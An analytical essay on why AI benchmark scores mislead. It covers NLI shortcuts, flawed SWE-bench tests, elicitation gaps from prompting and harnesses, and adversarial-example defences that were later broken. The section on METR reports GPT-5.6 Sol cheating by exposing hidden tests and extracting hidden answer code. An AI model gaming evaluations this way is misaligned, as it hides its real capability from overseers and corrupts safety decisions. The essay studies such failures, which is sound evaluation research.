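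These figures show that the clues existed, but not that the leading systems used them. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split each test into "easy" items, which their classifier had got right, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. They retrained three leading systems and scored them on both parts. The best of the three, DIIN, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Since the easy items made up 67% of the test, they account for 0.67 × 93.4 / 86.5, or about 72%, of DIIN's correct answers.

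Part of this gap may be unrelated to the clues, because items that one program gets wrong are often harder for others too. A score of 72.7% is still respectable on items where the clues pointed to the wrong answer. There is strong evidence that SNLI scores overstated what these systems could do, but weaker evidence about how much of their success came from clues in the hypothesis.

### A test in which the shortcut fails

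McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected a different shortcut that uses both sentences. A system could assume that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, this assumption gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so a system that learned it would rarely be penalized.

They wrote thirty sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each, making a test set called HANS. In half the pairs the shortcut gives the right answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong one. Here is an item of the second kind:

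- Premise: The senators were helped by the managers.
- Hypothesis: The senators helped the managers.

The hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, even though the premise contains every word of it. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns that could each plausibly do or undergo the action, so a system couldn't answer by judging which sentence was more likely. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data in the constructions they were testing.

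BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best at this task, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it scored 95–99% on items where the shortcut works. Where the shortcut fails, BERT scored 16% if the hypothesis reordered the premise's words, 4% if the hypothesis copied an unbroken run of them, and 16% if it copied a whole clause. Random guessing would give 50%. BERT scored zero on items like the one about the senators. Its average across all of HANS was about 55%, which could be mistaken for guessing. Only splitting the results by correct answer shows that BERT chose "entailment" almost every time.

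HANS was also hard for online workers, who averaged 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on items where the shortcut gives the right answer and items where it gives the wrong one, so the shortcut probably didn't cause their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 extra sentences built from the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of the original training set. Its HANS score rose to 100%, while its MultiNLI score barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. This is the most damaging result for MultiNLI, because it gave nearly identical scores to a version of BERT that failed most of the items that opposed the shortcut and a version that passed them all.

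The retrained model may have partly memorised the templates, since its score on passives like the senators example stayed at zero when the training data left them out. But BERT improved from 1% to 93% on one type of sentence with a relative clause, even when the training data left out that type.

Some later models have overcome the shortcut and others haven't. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-3 did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa after both had trained on MultiNLI, which suggests that size alone may not remove the shortcut. Yet *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports 98.5% for DeBERTa-v3-Base, another small model, on the part of HANS that reorders words, though this is a best case picked from a comparison of many models. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), models trained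 in the usual way still answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items, although that is the right answer for only half. None of these results covers the leading models of 2026.

Dataset builders learned from the episode. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a later and harder dataset, reported results for models that saw only the hypothesis. On its two hardest rounds, a model trained on the dataset scored about 43% with both the premise and the hypothesis, and about 42% with the hypothesis alone. The old clues no longer helped much, but the test also barely distinguished models that saw both sentences from models that saw only one.

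### Coding tests that rejected correct programs

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the bug and breaks nothing else. Some of these tests were unfair from the start, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. This smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability.

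OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

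The 59.4% applies only to problems OpenAI selected because a strong model struggled on them. These included 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model could honestly score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Scores rose slowly partly because models were running out of solvable problems, so the slow rise didn't necessarily mean that models were improving more slowly.

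GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced parts of some problems or solutions that they must have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of a repair when given only the problem's identifier.

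GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed them, but another model checked for this, and people reviewed the published examples. The evidence of exposure is therefore good, but the effect of exposure on scores is much less clear, and OpenAI gives no estimate. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

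OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, while software engineers working in groups of five found 249.

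### Which defects lower a score and which raise it

Tests that accept only one particular solution make scores too low, as do problem descriptions that omit a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour, because a model can do good work and still fail. Tests that check too little make scores too high, because an incomplete repair can pass. Scores also rise when a model has seen the problem or its solution in training.

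The SWE-bench Pro results must contain both kinds of error. The engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the defect they chose most often was insufficient testing. The remaining broken tasks, 24.7% of the total, had defects that should mostly lower scores. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be 75.3%, but the best model scored 80.3%. It must therefore have passed some tasks with unfair tests or descriptions. It may have guessed the missing requirements or memorized the original repairs. OpenAI found that models had some exposure to SWE-bench Pro, though less than to SWE-bench Verified.

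These errors don't necessarily cancel out. Two models that program equally well can get different scores, because a strict test fails a model that writes its own correct repair and passes one that has memorized the original. Differences in scores on such a benchmark therefore partly reflect what was in each model's training data.

Defects that lower scores are more worrying for safety decisions than defects that raise them. OpenAI uses coding progress as part of its Preparedness Framework, and an overly strict test can make a model look less capable than it is. Better elicitation would not correct this error unless the tester's prompt happened to reveal the requirement missing from the task description.

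### One set of attempts, three results

When a model breaks the rules of a test, the tester has to decide how to score it, and that decision affected GPT-5.6 Sol's measurement more than anything else. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the OpenAI model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test included over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

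METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol included code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

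| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 50 hours. It solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester drops the attempts that involved cheating, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon exceeds 50 hours only under the last rule, because the other two put the success rate below 50%.

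Each rule involves a doubtful assumption. Scoring the attempts as failures assumes the model couldn't do the work, when it may have been able to and taken an easier route. Scoring them as successes credits the model with programming it didn't do, although finding the exploit took a different skill, which a tester of cyber capabilities would want to know about. Leaving them out assumes the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the others. It also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

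METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on METR having caught all the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer rules might have produced a more usable result.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is reasonable, but less independent than one based on METR's own measurement. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR writes that this did not change its conclusions.

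### Examining the test instead of the model

The discoveries described here came mostly from examining the test, not from giving the model better prompts or a better harness. Gururangan and colleagues compared scores on different parts of an existing test, OpenAI's engineers read the hidden tests, and METR applied three scoring rules to the same attempts. McCoy and colleagues needed new answers from BERT, but they gave it harder questions and no extra help. OpenAI's search for memorised solutions is a partial exception, because it used varied prompts to draw out what the models remembered, though the aim was to learn whether the benchmark was still a fair test.

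Outsiders can often find errors of this kind without access to the model, even after the developer has retired it, if the tester has published the questions and saved the model's answers. This makes these errors easier to look for than a missed capability.

Some of these failures were also foreseeable, so they add less to the argument about unforeseen methods. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues tested SNLI with a simple classifier that already used each word of the hypothesis as a possible clue. They could have found the problem by rerunning the classifier without the premise, and they knew that an earlier dataset contained spurious patterns because they mentioned it. Researchers clearly accepted a result on SNLI that later work undermined, but the later work required no new technique.

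The SWE-bench Pro audit is better evidence that new methods will find more errors. OpenAI says AI agents made it practical to inspect prompts, tests and failed attempts at a scale that was previously too expensive. As models improve, similar audits should become cheaper and more thorough. Many of the errors they find will probably mean that a model was less capable than its score suggested, which is embarrassing for a developer but seldom dangerous. Overly strict tests can instead understate a model's ability. OpenAI's engineers found models that had fixed the bug correctly but received no credit.

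## Better prompts and harnesses for unchanged models

Even a test with fair questions and correct scoring can understate a model's ability if the prompt or harness limits what the model can do. On several occasions since 2022, researchers have multiplied a finished model's poor score by changing only the prompt or the harness. Because the model stayed the same, the difference between the two scores directly measures an elicitation gap.

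### Asking a model to show its working

In 2021, even models with more than 100 billion parameters did badly on multi-step problems, and making models larger often helped little. Testers usually gave the model a few example questions with answers but no working, followed by a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the examples, writing out the working before each answer. They called this chain-of-thought prompting.

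In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included an example problem with only its final answer, the model answered 27. When the same example also showed the working, the model subtracted 20 from 23 to get 3, added 6 and correctly answered 9.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples and used them on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. Without any retraining, the score of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, and the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, rose from 15.6% to 46.9%.

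A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of its input. If it has to answer a calculation immediately, it must finish the whole calculation before it writes the first digit, but if it can first write down an intermediate result, such as 3, it can use that number in the next step.

Wei and colleagues tested other possible explanations on LaMDA, another Google model, and found that it improved only when it wrote out the steps before the answer. It scored 14.3% on GSM8K that way, compared with 6.5% when it gave only the answer. To test whether the model just needed more computation, they had it write a row of dots before the answer, and it scored 6.4%. To test whether the worked examples just helped it draw on relevant knowledge, they moved the steps to after the answer, and it scored 6.1%.

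The method either didn't help small models or made them worse. An 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, and small models tended to write fluent reasoning that made no sense. A tester who tried the method only on a small model would have had good reason to drop it, and would have missed its benefit for large ones. For large models, the method could matter more than size. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 29.9% with written reasoning, while a version almost nine times as large scored 17.9% without it. Comparisons like this are the basis of compute-equivalent gain, which measures an elicitation method's benefit as the extra training compute needed for the same improvement.

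The result could also depend on who wrote the prompt. In a preliminary experiment, Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them could not write a chain of thought that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If only the first two had worked on the project, they might reasonably have reported that the model could not reverse a list.

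Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the worked examples were unnecessary. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write out its working. Then they gave the model the question and that working, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". This raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

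Not all of their improvements came from better reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% without the sentence and 54.8% with it. Guessing would give about 50%, so 12.7% suggests that many replies contained no usable answer. When Kojima and colleagues changed only the phrase that asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning, so almost the entire gap came from the format. The arithmetic gains remained after the same change. On MultiArith, the model scored 22.7% without reasoning and 79.3% with it. On CommonsenseQA, which mostly tests everyday knowledge, reasoning lowered the score slightly.

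### Tasks that models seemed unable to do

BIG-Bench contains 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of them as BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that they dropped tasks with too few examples, no human scores or answers that were hard to mark, and then every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. Which tasks remained depended on how testers had prompted the models as well as on what the models could do. GPT-3 and PaLM fell short of the average rater when testers asked for the answer directly.

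Prompting models to show their working changed the results on several BIG-Bench tasks. Date Understanding asks the model to work out a date from a short description, and PaLM's score on it rose from 49.0% to 65.3% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM's score on this task with that of an unaided sports enthusiast, who got 84%. PaLM scored 80.5% with bare answers and 95.4% with working, so whether it outperformed the person depended on the prompt.

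Models may answer some BIG-Bench Hard questions correctly without reasoning. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) points out that in a task about identifying shapes from drawing commands, the answer is "triangle" whenever the command L appears three times. Such shortcuts inflate scores, as do the clues in the language-inference datasets.

PaLM's improved score of 56.9% on GSM8K rose further, to 74.4%, when researchers had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. Wei and colleagues rightly concluded from their own result that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the same is true of the prompts they used.

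Developers now train this kind of reasoning into their models. OpenAI's current models, for instance, write private reasoning before they reply, even if the user doesn't ask for it. A tester in 2026 is therefore unlikely to repeat the exact 2021 mistake of not asking the model to show its working.

The idea of having models write out their working was available to testers in 2021, since other researchers had been training models to do it since 2017. But those researchers had not shown that a large model could already do it when given only a few examples or one sentence. This is a good example for the argument about unforeseen methods because the method was simple, took almost no resources, and contradicted a widely shared view of what large models could do.

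### Giving GPT-4 Turbo a debugger

Meta released CyberSecEval 2 in 2024, two years after chain-of-thought prompting appeared, but one of its tests did not let models write any reasoning. The test measured whether a model could exploit security flaws in programs written for the purpose. The model received a program's entire source code and had to reply with a single string of input that would trigger the flaw.

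On the buffer-overflow tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, overwriting the memory next to it. The benchmark paper concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their present state.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, thought that this format made the tasks unrealistically difficult. A human researcher forms a guess, tests it and revises it. Glazunov and Brand tested the models inside Project Naptime, a harness they had been building since 2023.

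Naptime lets the model reason at length. The model can look up any part of the program's code, run Python scripts for exact calculations, and use a debugger, which pauses the program at a chosen point and shows its memory. When the model reports success, the harness runs the program to check. Each attempt can take up to 16 steps. The tester runs several attempts, each from scratch, because a model rarely explored more than one idea efficiently within an attempt.

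Glazunov and Brand scored each task by its best result over one, ten or twenty attempts. This is fair here because an attacker could also see which attempt had worked. They ran the original prompt the same number of times, so readers can separate the effect of the harness from the effect of repeated attempts.

| GPT-4 Turbo's score | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
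| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, original prompt and crash detector | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Corrected memory tests, original prompt and crash detector | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Corrected memory tests, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Repeated attempts explain little of the rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on buffer overflows, although the first score came from one attempt under the old method and the second from ten with Naptime. Twenty attempts with the original prompt produced a score of only 0.20, and every success was a partial solution that earned half marks. A single attempt with Naptime scored 0.71.

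The other headline result, a rise from 0.24 to 0.76 on memory corruption, is much less impressive on inspection. The 0.24 was the best earlier score by any model; GPT-4 Turbo's own was 0.16. Glazunov and Brand also added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, which doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score to 0.32 without Naptime. They then found that some of the programs had an easy crash that the benchmark's designers had not intended. Once they removed it, Naptime scored 0.55 after twenty attempts and the original prompt scored 0.32. That gain is substantial but much smaller than the twentyfold gain on buffer overflows.

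Repeated attempts also helped GPT-4 Turbo less than one would expect from its single-attempt score. If it had a 36% chance of solving each memory-corruption task, and its attempts were independent, it would solve about 99% of them within ten attempts (1 − 0.64^10). It solved 69%. The tasks must have varied widely in difficulty, with the model solving some almost every time and others hardly ever. A tester who extrapolated from the single-attempt score would have overestimated how many tasks the model could solve in ten attempts.

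Like chain-of-thought prompting, Naptime did little for weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows after twenty attempts with the original prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Part of the reason is that the tools only help a model that can combine several of them correctly. The elicitation gap can therefore grow as models improve, because a stronger model can use tools that a weaker one could not. A harness's failure to help last year's model is weak evidence that it won't help this year's.

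Glazunov and Brand nearly underestimated a model themselves. Their prompt, like the original, did not mention that the model had to exploit a memory flaw. When they added one sentence to explain this, the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on buffer overflows rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 after twenty attempts. Doubling the number of steps Gemini 1.5 Pro could take also raised its memory-corruption score from 0.60 to 0.76. They had not searched thoroughly for the best settings, since the benchmark was not the main purpose of their work.

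Meta had concluded that models were far from doing well on the benchmark, and Naptime showed that this was wrong for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows. Meta's claim that models were unlikely to disrupt cybersecurity held up better. Glazunov and Brand more or less agreed with it, warning that the tools needed substantial progress before they would make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. Every benchmark task contains a flaw that the model can reach by typing input into one program, whereas much of the real work lies in deciding where to look in a large system. Glazunov and Brand called what the models had achieved "rather basic", which seems fair for 2024 but isn't evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

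This case is weak evidence that unforeseen methods will expose failures that current evaluations miss. By 2024, testers already knew about step-by-step reasoning, tools and repeated attempts, and Glazunov and Brand cite earlier papers on the first two. Meta's testers used a format that excluded these methods.

### One model, two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an article by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a series of moves. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human baseline, so a model that solves a game in many more actions than the baseline does not get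 full marks.

The two harnesses differed in how much they preserved between moves. In the standard harness, every company's model plays through the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation becomes too long, this harness replaces the older part with a summary (compaction).

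Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an official score of 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI looked through the records of the model's attempts and found that the harness had deleted its private reasoning after each action. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began to delete the oldest moves.

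OpenAI then ran the same model with its reasoning retained and compaction switched on. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Before this, ARC Prize had looked for the causes of such failures in the models themselves. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game and had AI agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning. This can show where a model went wrong, but it is less good at showing why, because a model that has lost its earlier conclusions can make the same mistake as one that never reached them.

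ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
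| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline scores are the best in each column and come from different levels of effort. The gap can be larger when effort is the same. At high effort it is 45 points, and the better result cost less than half as much. These results complicate Marius Hobbhahn's proposal to forecast future elicitation by extrapolating from what testers spend. A tester who had plotted the standard harness's scores against cost would have found that the best score came from the cheapest run, and would have had no reason to predict 99.9% from that trend.

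Astra scored 17.5% in the standard harness at low effort and 35.2% with no reasoning effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. At higher effort, Astra's notes were unusually good. It recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact shorthand, which probably explains how it reached 62.7% without access to its earlier reasoning.

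### Which score measures the model?

According to ARC Prize, the standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now reports and labels the two sets of results separately. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

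OpenAI argues that a test without these features measures the harness's defects along with the model. It trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and its own products preserve that reasoning. The argument is strong, because a person who lost every thought between moves of a puzzle would also do badly, and we wouldn't treat the result as a measure of their intelligence. But OpenAI is not neutral. It published the argument five days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took the lead with a score of 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

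François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a statement in which he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He had no objection to general settings that every customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

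The dispute matters most when people compare models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9%, and news reports set this beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, and admits that TNW's earlier coverage had made the same mistake. TNW also distinguishes the "assembled system" that scored 99.9% from the model on sale. That distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because by TNW's own account any developer can switch on the same features.

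Chollet's rule is harder to apply to results from other companies. NVIDIA reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. It also reports that GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% with another of its harnesses, compared with an official score of 0.4%. These would be the largest elicitation gaps of all, but the figures are NVIDIA's own. ARC Prize doesn't give outside developers access to its official games, so NVIDIA presumably used the public ones, and developers who can study the games may unintentionally adapt a harness to them.

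For safety purposes, the higher score is the one to use, because there is no reason to assume that an attacker would turn off Astra's memory. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models, as long as nobody treats its scores as the limit of what a model can do. Even the higher score doesn't show that Astra can handle open-ended work, because the games are small and their rules never change. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

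Neither of Astra's scores overturned the other, since ARC Prize published them together and explained the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to a real reversal. Its 7.8% score was correct for the harness that produced it, but anyone who concluded that the model could barely learn an unfamiliar game was wrong. Testing it with two settings that OpenAI already used in its products showed the error.

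### Settings that published studies leave out

Outsiders could find the problem because ARC Prize publishes its harness, its costs and recordings of the games. Most AI research discloses much less. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for academic papers from 2022 to 2026 that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. They kept 18,574 of the initial 112,303 records, and could retrieve and read the full text of 4,766.

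Only 21.2% of the full texts about reasoning models, and 2.2% of the abstracts, stated whether the model's reasoning was on or off. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test, which readers need to know which version of a changing product the researchers used. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not be able to tell that the study used a small, cheap model with no reasoning, tools or web search.

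Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such omissions can compound. If a test falls short of best practice in nine independent ways, and each reduces performance by 10%, the model retains 0.9^9, or 39%, of its performance. They acknowledge that the independence assumption is doubtful, because good tools can partly make up for a poor prompt. In their second example, which uses figures from published tests, a model retains only about 12% of its performance. That figure is less reliable, since several of the steps in the calculation change the model as well as the setting.

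The audit has other weaknesses. A language model extracted the data, and the researchers checked it mainly against other language models because they could not afford a large human panel. Their main finding is that the typical paper tests a model well behind the best one available, but this gap is about two-thirds smaller among the papers that state when the test took place. The finding also concerns the choice of model, not elicitation.

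Not reporting a setting also doesn't prove that the researchers chose it badly. Some of the papers that don't mention reasoning may well have had it switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor show that readers usually cannot tell a weak model from a weak test, but they do not claim that any particular conclusion is false. The missing details matter because Astra's scores of 35.2% and 99.9% would look like results for two very different models if ARC Prize had left out the settings.

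Testers could therefore correct much of the underestimation now by rerunning old tests with settings that developers already document and harnesses that already exist. This complicates the idea of retesting 2026 models in 2028. If many of the old results turned out to be too low, some of the errors might come from not using methods that testers already knew in 2026. The team would have to run each model with the best methods of 2026 and again with the best methods of 2028. Only the difference between those two scores would support the argument about unforeseen methods.

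## Defences that held until stronger attacks were tried

Testing whether a model can withstand attacks depends on the tester's skill just as much as using prompts and harnesses to help it succeed. The best record of this comes from image classifiers, which are programs that give a picture a label such as "dog" or "truck". Researchers have repeatedly reported that a defence protected a classifier, only for others to break it with a stronger attack.

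### Small changes that fool an image classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For images, researchers commonly define "slightly" as changing each colour value in each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The altered image looks the same as the original to a person.

Random noise of this size rarely fools a classifier. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave in a largely linear way, which lets many tiny effects add up. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves each value by 0.031 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.95. If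 the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017.

An attacker usually finds the harmful direction by computing the gradient, which shows how a small change to each colour value would affect the model's error. The attack changes the picture slightly in the direction that increases the error, then repeats both steps while staying within the limit.

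Researchers score a defence by the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly after an attack. The defence's inventors usually choose the attack. A score of 80% means that this attack failed on 80% of the pictures. Other permitted changes to those pictures might still fool the model, so the share it would label correctly under every permitted change is at most 80% and may be much lower.

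### Every unproven defence at one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model but had no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine made the gradient useless to an attacker, whether or not their inventors intended it. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, within the limits that each defence's inventors had set.

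One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of on-off switches, more of which turn on as the value rises. A small change in the value usually flips no switch, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and ordinary attacks have no gradient to follow. The inventors knew this and designed a special attack, against which their model's accuracy was 50%, or 80% with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with the correct labels). Athalye and colleagues kept the switches but computed the gradient as if each one turned on gradually. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it.

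Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its inventors tested it with an attack prepared for a few fixed resizing and padding patterns, and reported 32.8% accuracy. They considered a broader attack computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random patterns and reduced accuracy to zero.

Pictures that fooled these models had existed all along, but the original attacks missed them because nobody had properly adapted the attacks to the defence. Some of the original results already contained signs that the attacks were too weak. The model with thermometer encoding and adversarial training scored 80% against an attacker with full access, but 67% against altered pictures prepared using a different model. An attacker with full access could have used those same pictures, so the 80% had to be too high. An attack with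 no limit on how much it may change a picture should also always succeed, since it can replace a dog with a truck. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Checks like these can expose a weak test before anyone has invented a better one.

Seven failures out of nine is unusually good evidence of how often one kind of result fails, because Athalye and colleagues re-tested the whole set instead of picking defences that looked weak. Nine is still a small sample, and one of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its inventors said they had not intended as a defence. Only four of the nine had released complete source code, so Athalye and colleagues rebuilt the others, and a rebuilt defence may be weaker than the original. For thermometer encoding, at least, they reproduced the 80% score with the inventors' attack before breaking the model with their own attack.

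### Thirteen more defences, two years later

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. The share of new defences whose inventors tried such an attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020).

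The table gives examples from both re-tests. The permitted changes differ between some rows, so the defences are not directly comparable.

| How the defence works | Re-test | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraws the picture to look more typical | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
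| Combines classifiers that each learn a different yes-or-no task | 2020 | 57% | Under 5% |
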